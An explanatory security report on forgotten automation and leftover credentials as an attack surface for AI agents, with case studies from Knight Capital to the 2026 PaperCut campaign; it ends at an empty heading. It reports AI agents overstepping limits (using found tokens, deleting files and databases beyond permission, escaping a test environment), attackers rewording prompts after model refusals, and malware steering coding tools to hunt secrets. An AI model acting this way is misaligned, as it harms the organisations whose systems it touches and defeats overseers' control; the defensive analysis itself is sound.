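# Undocumented legacy automation as an attack surface for autonomous AI agents

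## What forgotten automation is and how an AI agent comes upon it

Legacy automation is old scripts, scheduled jobs, programs and control equipment that still run on their own, or would if something triggered them. It copies files between departments overnight, renews licences, opens valves and pays bills. Much of it is still in place after the people who understood it have left, and its passwords often still work. Organisations now also run AI agents, which are language models that work on a task over many steps using tools such as a command line, a browser or other programs' interfaces. Some of these agents have found forgotten automation and used it. Such automation is therefore a part of the organisation's attack surface that few people watch. The attack surface is all the points where someone or something could get into a system or misuse it.

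A wholesaler might pay its suppliers with a script. At two every morning, the script reads the day's approved invoices from a shared folder, logs in to the bank's payment service and sends the money. The accountant who wrote it left six years ago. The script logs in through a service account, which is an account used by a program rather than a person. It uses a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves to a system that its holder may act. Here the credential is a password, and it still works. A credential's scope is the set of systems and actions it gives access to. The accountant only needed to send payments, but she chose a wider package of permissions on the bank's form, so the password also allows changes to suppliers' account numbers. Security staff use the term "non-human identity" for any account, key or token that software, including an AI agent, uses to identify itself.

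Two standard practices would have helped. Least privilege, which means giving an account or program only the access its task needs, would have excluded permission to change account numbers. Rotation, which means replacing a credential so that the old one stops working, would have locked out anyone who copied the password in the past six years, including the accountant.

Suppose the wholesaler buys new accounting software and somebody switches off the script's nightly schedule. The script becomes dormant code, which nobody uses but a single command could still start. Its password still works although nobody needs it any more, which makes it a stale credential. Waterworks and power stations have the same problem with their operational technology, the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps, valves and generators.

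### Old, undocumented, orphaned, exposed

The payment script meets at least three of these four conditions, which makes them easy to confuse. It is old. It is undocumented, because no current record shows what it does, what depends on it or who is responsible for it. It is orphaned, because the person responsible has left and nobody took over. Its password may also be an exposed credential, meaning a working credential that can be read by people or programs not meant to have it. That depends on who can open the folder that holds it.

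Any of the four can occur alone. A payroll program from 1994 is only old if it has a maintenance team, an up-to-date manual and a well-guarded password. A data pipeline at Meta (2026) was undocumented but had an owner and was in daily use. When Meta's engineers pointed AI agents at its more than 4,100 files, written guidance for the agents covered about 5% of the code, and most of the rules for changing it safely were known to the engineers but not written down. A script is orphaned but fully documented if a contractor writes it in March, describes every step and leaves in April, and the firm's register correctly lists its owner as "none". A new, properly recorded key is exposed if its developer mistakenly pastes it into a chat channel with four hundred members on the day it is created.

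The distinction matters because each problem needs its own remedy. A good manual doesn't secure a leaked key, and rotating the key doesn't settle who would notice if the payments stopped or went to the wrong place. The problems also cause different kinds of harm. Exposure lets in people who should have no access, while a missing record leads people with legitimate access to make mistakes.

### What an agent can do that a script cannot

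The payment script runs the same steps every night. If the bank refuses the login, the script logs an error and stops. It won't search for another password because nobody programmed it to.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other government cyber agencies, describes agents as systems that pursue underspecified objectives, make their own plans and take actions. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) uses security monitoring to show how agents differ from fixed rules. A conventional monitor checks a set stream of data against set thresholds, while an agent can follow a suspicious sign to related users, machines and logs, and choose its next step based on what it finds.

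A manager at the wholesaler might ask such an agent why one supplier didn't get paid. The agent reads the error log, opens the script to see what the error refers to, and finds the password. Trying the password is a reasonable way to learn whether the login is at fault. If it works, the quickest way to finish the job is to send the missing payment. Each step looks like competent troubleshooting, but nobody decided that the agent could use the firm's bank login.

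In testing, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found and used access tokens that belonged to other users, including one for the code-hosting service GitHub, according to the news site The American Bazaar. Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, tried to measure how often such behaviour occurs. Goel built a simple agent on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, gave it five tools and ran it ten times in each of four scenarios without safeguards. When the agent needed only to read and write files, it used the more powerful command line in four of ten runs. When its environment contained secrets, all ten runs counted as unsafe. Forty runs of scenarios built to show a risk are weak evidence of how often it occurs in an office, and OpenAI has since released stronger models. The runs do show that the behaviour does not require unusual conditions, and Goel found that light safeguards reduced it substantially.

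### Three ways of meeting

An agent can come upon forgotten automation by accident, on a legitimate task. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes a test in which an agent was asked to clean up a folder of five files that held real rubbish and an old backup of important credentials. In a version with terse instructions, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running the model Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five files, though it had permission to remove only two. A related benchmark, *SNARE* (2026), ran four coding agents with five models on harmless requests and found that 19.51% of the tasks led to unauthorised actions on top of the requested ones. The tasks were generated to draw out this behaviour, so that figure is too high an estimate for everyday work. Such actions have also happened outside tests, as when a coding agent deleted the software company PocketOS's database with a token it had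 found.

Developers also cause such encounters when they test or train a model. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models, during an evaluation of their hacking ability, had left the test environment and reached the production database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They got there by combining exposed credentials with previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI had deliberately weakened the models' refusals to measure the most they could do. The SANS Internet Storm Center stresses this in *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* to counter alarmed readings of the event. The weakened refusals make the case a poor guide to how a released model behaves, though the exposed credentials were real.

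Finally, an agent can come upon forgotten automation under an attacker's direction. Attackers can run their own agents to search a target, or steer somebody else's agent by planting instructions in text it will read, which is called prompt injection. In the scenario where Goel hid instructions in a code repository's files, nine of ten unprotected runs were unsafe.

These routes call for different defences. A filter for hostile text may stop a planted instruction, but it would not help with the clean-up task, where the agent read nothing hostile. *Overeager Coding Agents* makes the same criticism of earlier safety tests, which relied on risky tools, malicious requests or injected content and so could not detect an agent that simply misjudged how far its permission went.

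### The confused deputy and ambient authority

Security researchers have two terms for what goes wrong here, both older than language models. The first, "confused deputy", comes from a 1988 paper by the programmer Norm Hardy. *The Confused Deputy* describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates written code into a form the machine can run, and customers could name a file to receive its debugging notes. The engineers also wanted the compiler to collect usage statistics in its home directory, so they gave it permission to write there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A customer learned the billing file's name and entered it as the destination for the debugging notes. Because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, the operating system allowed the request, and the billing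 information was lost.

Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler running with authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, with no way to specify which it was using for a given file. A "confused deputy" is thus a program that uses its own authority for a purpose the grantor never intended. Hardy also makes a point that applies directly to old automation. The code that wrote the debugging notes was correct at first and became wrong when somebody later added a permission. To foresee this, the programmers would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

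The wholesaler's script can go wrong in the same way with no AI involved. It was safe enough while only the accountant could edit the invoice folder. Then the firm opened the folder to the sales team, and although the script hasn't changed, anyone in sales can now trigger a bank payment by adding a line to the file.

Agents bring the problem back in a less predictable form. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) traces this to a separation of roles, in which the user who asks, the model that chooses the action, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be distinct. Tymshare's compiler wrote files only where its code specified, whereas a language model chooses its actions anew each time, based partly on text that strangers may have written. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance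 describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to finance, email and contracts. An attacker who takes over one minor tool in the agent's workflow can alter contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because the trusted agent carried out every step.

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines the other term, ambient authority, as authority that its user exercises but does not select. It compares this to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens by itself for anyone who is allowed through. Suppose the wholesaler's bank accepts any request that comes from the payments server. Then every program on that server can pay people. If the firm installs an agent there to free up disk space, the agent can pay people too, though nobody thought its job involved the bank.

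Goel uses the term more loosely, to include passwords and keys that an agent can find in its environment. This looser use is common, but it blurs a useful distinction. An agent running on the payments server exercises the server's authority without choosing to. An agent that finds a password in a file has to retrieve it and submit it, a separate act that a monitor could record or block. Hardy's term, "confused deputy", doesn't fit this second agent well either, because a confused deputy misuses authority it was given, and this agent was never given authority over the bank.

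### What agents change, and what they may not

Agents may make forgotten automation more dangerous, because they can search with little effort and lack the staff's unwritten knowledge of what not to touch.

Nobody misused the wholesaler's password for six years because nobody had reason to open that folder. A person would have needed days to search the firm's shared drives for anything useful, but an agent may read them in passing. The SANS Internet Storm Center tells defenders to assume that agents that run code will "find and pull any thread you leave loose". The Record reported a similar warning about software flaws from Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who said that AI tools in skilled hands make it more likely that people will find and exploit weaknesses at scale. Flaws in code differ from leftover passwords, but both are easier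 to find when searching takes less effort.

Meta's pipeline is the best illustration of unwritten knowledge. Its code contained dozens of values marked "deprecated", which normally means that something will be removed. These values must never be removed, because the system needs them to read stored data. Without that knowledge, and with no colleague to tell them the label was misleading, the agents guessed, explored and guessed again, and often produced code that ran but was subtly wrong.

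The opposing view is that AI agents have run into an old problem of poor security hygiene. The SANS Internet Storm Center holds that AI does not change the remedy, which is least privilege, short-lived credentials and monitoring of machine accounts. Surapani and colleagues say that none of the security principles they apply is new, and Goel attributes many of the risks to excessive access rather than novel vulnerabilities. *Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026) argues from experience at Yahoo that newly hired engineers lack the same knowledge as agents and go through the same cycle of guessing at conventions, breaking unstated rules and using up senior colleagues' time. Agents can also recover some of this knowledge. Meta had more than fifty specialised agents read the pipeline and write down what they learned, and in preliminary tests on six tasks, agents with those notes needed about 40%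 fewer tool calls.

The two views are largely compatible, since one is mostly about the size of the danger and the other about the cure. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance supports both, stating that organisations should handle agents within their existing security frameworks and that autonomy amplifies the damage from misconfigurations and poor oversight. The views differ on whether existing security practices, carried out at the same pace as before, are still enough. If an agent found and used a leftover automation within hours, when people with the same access had passed it by for years, that is evidence for the greater danger. If an ordinary control would have stopped both the agent and a human intruder, that favours the hygiene view. Strong evidence against the hygiene view would be an organisation that was compromised despite having applied the ordinary controls properly.

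## Retired trading code that ran again at Knight Capital in 2012

On the morning of 1 August 2012, trading code that the US broker Knight Capital had retired nine years earlier started sending orders to the stock market. Within about 45 minutes, Knight had made millions of unintended trades, on which it eventually lost more than $460 million. No AI or intruder was involved. The most detailed public account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

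Knight generally accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. Some of that trading went through SMARS, an automated program that received a "parent" order from another part of Knight's system and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges to fill it. If a customer wanted 10,000 shares, SMARS might buy 2,000 on one exchange and 500 on another, continuing until it had all 10,000. Stopping at the right point required a running count of the shares bought.

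### Why the code ran

The retired code was a function of SMARS called Power Peg. While Knight used it, a counter added up the shares traded for each parent order and stopped Power Peg once the order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers, where a single setting could still start it.

In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in SMARS's code so that another application could use it. After the move, the counter no longer stopped Power Peg. Knight didn't test Power Peg afterwards, so nobody noticed the fault, which did no harm for seven years.

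The New York Stock Exchange then announced a programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August 2012, and Knight wrote new code for SMARS so that its customers could take part. To activate the new code, Knight reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order that determines which function the router uses. A "yes" that had once activated Power Peg would now activate the new code. This was safe only if Power Peg was removed from every server, which Knight intended to do in the same release.

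From 27 July Knight installed the release in stages. SMARS ran on eight servers, and a technician failed to copy the new code to one of them. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring one to do so. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth read the same flag, started Power Peg and rapidly sent child orders for every parent order it received, regardless of how many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were filled, but that information never reached SMARS.

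Knight's technology staff tried to find the fault while the system was still trading. In one attempt, they uninstalled the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Undoing the latest change is a sensible thing to try for a fault on release day, but here it spread the fault to those seven servers. Power Peg was present on them too, and orders were still arriving with the flag set to "yes", which activated Power Peg once the new code was gone. The SEC does not explain whether the uninstall restored the old code or the old code had been there all along.

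Hardy's compiler failed in a similar way when a later change elsewhere made correct code harmful. Power Peg also needed no password of its own because it ran inside a program that already had access to the exchanges. This makes it a case of ambient authority, and rotating all of Knight's credentials would not have helped.

### What 212 orders turned into

The eighth server's fault, and its spread to the others, affected 212 parent orders from customers. SMARS turned these orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. That averages roughly 19,000 trades per customer order and about 1,500 trades a second.

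Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies that it had not meant to buy. It had also sold short about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others, meaning that it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them later. In 37 stocks, the price changed by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half of the volume, so other people in the market got better or worse prices than they otherwise would have.

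The Associated Press reported in *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013) that Knight's shares lost three-quarters of their value in two days. Getco, a rival trading firm, helped rescue Knight, and the two merged in 2013.

### The warnings and the missing limits

Knight had a warning an hour and a half before the market opened. At about 8:01 a.m., an internal system began sending a group of staff what would total 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". A separate batch of orders, meant for pre-market trading, had triggered them. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Even a careful reader might have ignored one, because it seemed to confirm that a function retired in 2003 was off.

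Knight had few ways to stop the trading once it began. Most of its controls against mistaken orders applied before orders reached SMARS, its router, and nothing compared the orders leaving SMARS with those that had entered it. A cap on order prices did not apply to the 212 orders because Knight had received them before the market opened.

The unexplained positions piled up in an account that Knight used for trades its systems could not match to a customer's order. The account had a limit of $2 million, but no automatic control enforced it. Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened. Their monitoring tool showed positions but not their limits, issued no alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. Because the account held positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new ones were coming from.

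The SEC names three ordinary measures that could have prevented the episode or exposed the fault beforehand:

- a second person checking the installation in July 2012
- a procedure that fed the emails into Knight's monitoring
- a rule in 2005 that staff retest Power Peg after altering it

Deleting the code in 2003 would have worked too, as would creating a new flag.

However, some of these measures, such as retesting, depend on somebody remembering that Power Peg exists. A program that blocks further orders once the firm's total position reaches a ceiling doesn't require that knowledge. Knight had no such ceiling for the firm as a whole. One would not have kept Power Peg from starting, but it would have limited the loss whichever piece of code was responsible, so this kind of control seems more dependable for forgotten automation.

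### The Market Access Rule

By 2012, Knight was already subject to Rule 15c3-5, known as the Market Access Rule. The SEC adopted it in November 2010, and Knight had to comply from July 2011. The rule requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls that block erroneous or duplicate orders, and orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital limit. Brokers must also keep a written description of these controls, review them at least once a year and have the chief executive certify that the controls comply with the rule.

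The SEC found failures under each of those headings. It also faulted Knight under the rule's general duty to manage risk, because Knight lacked controls to prevent the activation of code that it no longer intended to use but had left on servers with market access.

Knight's compliance department assessed the firm's controls before the rule's deadline, but it mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked. Nobody asked what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, and later reviews did not consider unused code on the servers. The written description of the controls was incomplete for a year. An early version left out a trading group that produced a significant share of Knight's orders, and Knight added another important desk only in July 2012, weeks before the accident. Reviewers spent much of their time correcting the document before they could evaluate its contents.

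An earlier accident had also given Knight a reason to check its systems more closely. In October 2011, one of its desks kept using data from a weekend disaster test when trading resumed on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved and added an item to a checklist, but did not consider whether other systems might send mistaken orders for other reasons.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of what the accident cost it, and agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its software development and risk controls. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

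### What later rules ask of trading firms

The EU's main rules on the subject are in RTS 6, a regulation that has applied since January 2018. It requires firms to test a trading algorithm before deploying or substantially updating it, to record who made and who approved each material change, and to be able to cancel all outstanding orders in an emergency. Two provisions fit the Knight case closely. A firm must have a throttle that disables a trading strategy after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Its real-time monitoring must raise alerts within five seconds of the event.

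A throttle of that kind on SMARS's output could have stopped Power Peg early, even if nobody knew what Power Peg was. The testing requirement is less certain to have caught it. The 2005 change would probably have required a test, but programmers normally test the functions they expect to use.

In supervisory statement SS5/18, issued in June 2018, the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority expects firms to keep an inventory of their trading algorithms and the risk controls on them. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has since extended record-keeping to financial firms' computer systems in general. Whether such an inventory would have included Power Peg depends on how a firm draws it up. If each desk lists the algorithms it trades with, a function that nobody has used for nine years will be missing. To find it, the firm has to start from the code installed on its servers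 and ask what each part is for. Knight's 2011 inventory of its controls is a warning, because it was a real exercise but confirmed only what people already knew about.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority returned to algorithmic trading controls in August 2025 with a review of firms that trade with their own money. It compared their controls with RTS 6 and found both good practice and weaknesses, including uneven documentation. The SEC had also found incomplete paperwork at Knight after the 2012 accident.

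### JPMorgan's spreadsheets

Even new financial automation can be poorly understood. In 2012 JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's surplus deposits, lost around $6 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay. That January, the office had adopted a new model of value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio might lose in a day under normal conditions. The bank's task force reported in January 2013 that the model ran on a series of spreadsheets and that staff had to copy and paste data from one to the next.

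To measure how much a rate had moved, the spreadsheet was supposed to divide the change by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rose from 90 to 110, the spreadsheet calculated a change of 10% (20/200) instead of 20% (20/100). The task force concluded that the error probably halved the measured volatility and so lowered the estimate of risk. The spreadsheet did not make any trades, and the task force gave several other reasons for the loss, including the trading strategy and poor supervision.

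These spreadsheets were neither orphaned nor dormant in the sense used for the wholesaler's script. The model's builder still worked at the bank, and the bank's reviewers knew that the manual process was error-prone. They approved the model on the understanding that the office would automate the calculation, but nobody checked whether it had. Independently recalculating a few values would have exposed the error in the formula.

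### The AI tool in the Binance theft

AI had no role in either of these cases. It did have a role in the theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026. According to published accounts, the attackers used current employees' computers and credentials. The accounts do not show that an AI tool reached forgotten financial automation.

Constantin (2026) summarises Binance's incident report in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*. In June, an engineer on Binance's wallet team downloaded a developer tool that attackers had tampered with. Binance detected the infection, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but by then the attackers had learned what the engineer worked on and with whom. In September, they approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, with a fake recruitment process that ended in a coding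 test containing malware.

On 20 October they used that engineer's computer and an internal Binance AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs withdrawals. Within four minutes they had emptied five internet-connected wallets of 233 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, and then moved on to others. The FBI and the US Secret Service attributed the theft to a North Korean hacking group (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). North Korea denies it.

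Binance's *Security Incident Update*, posted the day after the theft, reported no evidence that the wallets' private keys had leaked. The attackers apparently did not need the keys, because they could submit withdrawals to a service authorized to approve them. The attack resembles Hardy's confused deputy more than Power Peg, because the signing service was in daily use and somebody was responsible for it.

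The credentials also seem to have been current. The June reset covered the first engineer's credentials but could not undo what the attackers had learned. Cabral (2026), in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*, reports that Binance decommissioned the affected engineers' credentials after the theft, which suggests that they had still been valid for people doing their jobs. Some of the access may have been new. EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* reports that Binance's co-chief executive Yi He said in November that the company had loosened some permissions during its AI push that year, but in that report Yi He did not connect those permissions to the theft.

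In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal lists "credential reuse" and "an over-broad deployment permission" among the steps of the attack. Segal does not say how old that permission was, so it could have been left over from an earlier project. It is also unclear how much the AI tool did by itself. Segal considers its use the only new element and says none of the other steps required a model.

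Segal's main advice is to run unvetted code only on a disposable virtual machine (a simulated computer), which he says "removes the entire attack". That would probably have contained the coding test. It might not have helped in June, when the engineer may have had no reason to regard the developer tool as unvetted. A narrower deployment permission would have helped later by limiting what the attackers could do with the stolen credentials.

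## Unused accounts and leftover keys in attackers' hands, from Colonial Pipeline to Nx

Attackers got into Colonial Pipeline in 2021 and Microsoft in late 2023 through accounts that nobody was using, whereas the thieves at Binance used the credentials of people doing their jobs. Neither company reported that the attackers used AI, so the two cases give a baseline for the damage a forgotten account could do before AI agents became common.

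### Colonial Pipeline's old remote access

Colonial runs a 5,500-mile pipeline system that carries about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. On 7 May 2021 it discovered that DarkSide, a criminal group, had encrypted its office computers and was demanding a ransom. A month later Joseph Blount, Colonial's chief executive, testified to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, which published the transcript in *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (2022).

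Blount said the attackers had probably come in through an old profile on the company's VPN, an encrypted connection that lets employees reach the internal network from outside. The profile "was not intended to be in use", but it still accepted logins. It required only a password, whereas Colonial's normal remote access also required a security token. The attackers entered on 29 April, eight days before Colonial noticed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Colonial CEO Defends Hack Response and Offers Lessons Learned*.

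Blount told the senators that the password was complicated, but that didn't help because the attackers apparently never had to guess it. In House testimony the next day, he said that an employee seemed to have used the same username and password on another website and that the hackers had obtained them there, according to the Texas Food and Fuel Association's summary, *Colonial CEO Says Poor Password Practices Led to Ransomware Attack*.

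The password was thus a stale credential. Blount said that Colonial could not see the profile it opened and that the profile had not shown up in penetration tests, in which specialists try to break in with the owner's permission. A senator asked why Colonial had not taken up the Transportation Security Administration's offer of a security review. Blount answered that the two sides had only postponed it, and that the review would probably have missed the profile anyway because it takes the form of a questionnaire. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but he seems right, because staff can report only what they already know. Knight's inventory of its trading controls had the same problem.

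The attackers used the login to enter Colonial's office network. They copied nearly 100 gigabytes of data in two hours and then locked the computers. By the time of the hearing, the security firm Mandiant had found no evidence that they reached the operational technology that runs the pipeline. Colonial shut down the pipeline because it could not rule that out. The shutdown lasted from Friday to the following Wednesday, and nearly 16,000 filling stations ran out of fuel. Colonial paid a ransom of 75 bitcoins, then worth $4.4 million, and the Justice Department later recovered 63.7 of them.

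During the shutdown, Colonial's staff ran small parts of the pipeline by hand. Blount told the senators that many of the people who knew how to run it without computers had retired or soon would.

Colonial would have closed this route by deleting the old profile or by protecting it with the security token the company already used elsewhere.

### Microsoft's test account and test application

On 12 January 2024 Microsoft detected intruders in its corporate systems. It identified them as Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. In its guidance for other organisations, Microsoft (2024) traces the break-in to an account in an old test tenant, a separate environment in its cloud. The account had no second login factor, and the attackers found its password by spraying, which means trying a few common passwords on many accounts.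 They kept the number of attempts low and sent them through home internet connections, so the traffic looked like that of ordinary users.

The test account led to an old test application, a non-human identity with its own permissions and a high level of access to Microsoft's corporate environment. The attackers used the application to give themselves access to employees' mailboxes. They also created further applications, a technique that can preserve access after a company closes the original account. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Provides Defense Guidance After Nation-State Compromise* (2024) reports that the email accounts they read included those of senior leaders. In March 2024 Microsoft disclosed that the group had used information from the stolen email to get into some of the company's source code repositories and internal systems.

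Microsoft had forgotten both the account and the application, and they needed different remedies. A second login factor would have protected the account, but it would not have reduced the application's permissions, which were far greater than a disused test could justify. Microsoft's guidance does not explain why the application had them. It advises other organisations to review the privileges of every identity, especially those that nobody recognises or uses any more.

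Microsoft also says that if the same team set up the test tenant today, company policy would require the second factor. That is reassuring about new tenants, but it is little evidence about other old ones. Colonial similarly had a sound rule for remote access and an old profile that fell outside it. When an organisation tightens its rules, the new rules often apply only to what it sets up next, so it can describe its current standards accurately while some older accounts don't meet them.

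### The Nx packages

An old default setting also played a part in the attack on Nx, a free tool for building and testing software. Nx has about 6 million installations a week. According to the maintainers' account in *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025), attackers published malicious versions of Nx packages on 26 August 2025 on npm, a public registry of code packages. The malicious versions stayed there for four hours.

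The attackers had stolen the token that Nx used to publish its packages. They got it through a flaw in an automated check on proposed code changes, which let outsiders run commands inside Nx's project on GitHub. Those commands could alter the project because Nx still had a years-old permission setting. GitHub had made read-only access the default for new projects in February 2023 but did not change existing ones. The leftover was the permission, since the publishing token was in regular use.

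Frequent security audits had missed the combination. Nx has since stopped using a stored publishing token. The registry now checks that each release comes from Nx's own release system, and a person must approve it with a second login factor. This seems a stronger remedy than correcting the one setting, because an attacker who exploited another flaw in the automation would have no publishing token to steal.

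The malware collected passwords, keys and tokens from developers' machines and posted them in public repositories (project folders on GitHub) under the victims' own accounts. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* reports that over 1,700 users had secrets leaked. GitGuardian (2025), a company that scans code for exposed credentials, found 2,349 distinct secrets in 1,079 of the repositories, and about half of the secrets still worked.

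The attackers then used the leaked GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public. Wiz counted more than 6,700 of these repositories, belonging to at least 480 accounts, while GitGuardian counted 10,767. The two firms do not reconcile their figures. GitGuardian found another 82,901 secrets in the newly public code, of which 11,168 (about 13%) were valid. It does not say how many of the valid secrets were still needed and how many had been forgotten.

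Many victims were slow to replace their stolen credentials. GitHub soon took down the repositories of stolen secrets, but this did not disable the keys in them. More than 24 hours later, almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens that Wiz examined still worked. The share was still almost 80% on the evening of 29 August and fell to about 5% only after GitHub cancelled tokens in bulk. Wiz contacted more than 50 large organisations, and the vast majority had not known that the attack affected them. This was partly because the malware often left its traces in employees' personal accounts, where their employers had no logs.

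### How the AI tools on those machines responded

The malware also looked for three AI coding tools on the developer's machine: Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Amazon's Q. It instructed any it found to search for and list files likely to contain secrets. This is close to Hardy's confused deputy, because the developer had given the tool authority to read files for programming work and the attacker used that authority to find secrets.

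The malware's attempts to use AI tools mostly failed. GitGuardian found 366 systems on which the malware had targeted an AI tool, and only 95 of them, or 26%, had produced the list. In Wiz's own sample, the attempts succeeded in under a quarter of cases.

Refusals account for only part of the failures. According to Wiz, Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests and Gemini a smaller share. Almost a quarter of the Gemini attempts failed because the tool's default settings confined it to the project folder. In other cases, the tool had run out of paid credit or its owner had never set it up properly. In many others, the tool complied but searched only Nx's own folder and returned 14 or 15 harmless files. The attackers changed the wording of their instructions during the attack. Wiz found that describing the job as penetration testing led to refusals.

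Wiz examined over 20,000 files that the attackers obtained through the AI searches that worked, and found fewer than 100 distinct working secrets. The conventional part of the malware, which collected credentials from standard places, did much better. On this evidence, an AI search in August 2025 was a poor substitute for checking a short list of the usual locations. It does not show how well agents find forgotten keys, which tend to be in unusual locations, and the models have improved a great deal since. The finding about the folder restriction may hold up longer, because the restriction worked without the model having to recognise a malicious request.

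### A novice with somebody else's agent

By early 2026 attackers were using AI agents themselves. One attacker broke into a server, copied agents onto it and used it as a base for attacking others. The server's owner noticed, saved the attacker's working folder and gave it to security researchers, who analyzed it in OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*. The folder held more than 1,000 sessions, mostly with Anthropic's Claude Code and a few with OpenAI's Codex, and records of breaches at 14 or more companies.

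The attacker did little of the work himself. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that he often gave only a vague instruction to examine a target. The agent then looked for services open to the internet, identified possible weaknesses, wrote the attack code, confirmed that it had access and gathered data. He was also careless, and once asked Claude to edit a CV that contained his full name. There is no evidence in the logs that he made money from the thefts.

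The models' safeguards blocked him ten times, nine in Claude and one in Codex. He claimed to be doing authorised security testing, and when a model refused, he reworded the request. In the Nx attack, a similar claim had made AI tools more likely to refuse. One plausible explanation for the difference is that the Nx malware could not respond to a refusal, whereas a person could try again. The models were also different. OALABS Research opposes stricter refusals because professional testers describe their work in the same terms, and Claude blocked the OALABS researchers several times while they were building a program to analyse the logs.

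The attacker appears to have entered the 14 companies mainly through unpatched or otherwise vulnerable services. OALABS Research devotes part of its analysis to "N-day" exploits, which are attacks on publicly known flaws, and Help Net Security says the attacker took credentials once he was inside. But Help Net Security does not say how he entered each company, so he may have used old passwords to get into some of them.

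The attacker's own access to Claude is a clearer case of a misused credential. His copy had belonged to a software developer, who used it for website design. An intruder got into the developer's server on 2 February 2026, and two weeks later the attacker had a copy of the whole machine, including a Claude installation that still worked. The credential was exposed rather than stale, since the developer had been using it, and replacing it promptly after the break-in would probably have cut the attacker off from that account. He might soon have switched to another, because the folder also contained other people's stolen Claude installations.

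### The PaperCut campaign

A much larger operation followed at the end of August. On 27 August 2026, PaperCut, whose software schools and offices use to track and charge for printing, published a security advisory about flaws in the versions that customers run on their own servers. GreyNoise (2026), a firm that studies attackers through a network of decoy sensors, reconstructed what happened next.

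On 31 August an attacker, probably a Russian speaker, began using AI to develop a working attack on the flaws. Just under four hours later, the attacker broke into a real organisation for the first time. A little over two hours after that, the attacker had domain administrator rights there, which give control over the accounts and computers on the organisation's Windows network. The next morning hundreds of agents, running a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek inside OpenAI's Codex software, broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. GreyNoise eventually counted 440 servers, belonging to 395 organisations that it could name, in 48 countries, and nearly half of the servers were in education. A separate investigation by the security firm Blackpoint, reported by SC Media, also found that the attacker had used AI at every stage from studying the flaws to carrying out the attack.

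Attackers got into all of these servers through unpatched flaws rather than old passwords. It would be harsh to call the servers neglected, since their owners had had less than a week to install the fix.

Leftovers mattered more in the next stage. The attacker obtained domain administrator rights at only 12 organisations, and GreyNoise describes three routes to them:

- The print server held powerful credentials, which the attacker extracted.
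- The organisation had never fixed two flaws that dated from 2021.
- The print software ran under a service account with domain administrator rights, or on the very server that controls the network.

Going five years without installing a patch is neglect. Giving the service account so much power violated least privilege, because a program that counts printed pages doesn't need to control every computer in a school. GreyNoise does not say how many of the 12 were compromised by each route or whether the extracted credentials were still in use, so the share due to forgotten access is unknown.

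We also can't conclude that good defences saved the other 428 servers, because the attacker did not follow up every break-in immediately, and had collected credentials from 280 servers by the time GreyNoise last looked. Where the attacker gained full control, it took between 5 and 144 minutes. GreyNoise still concludes that ordinary hardening helps, and reports that a web filter run by the internet company Cloudflare stopped at least one attempt.

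The agents did not fully obey the attacker either. Their target list was supposed to leave out 28 countries, including Russia, China and Brazil, but by GreyNoise's country figures, 20 of the 440 servers were in excluded countries. GreyNoise has no explanation yet. *SNARE* found coding agents doing more than harmless requests called for, and an agent that exceeds a criminal's instructions in the same way may attack victims the criminal meant to spare.

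### What agents changed for attackers

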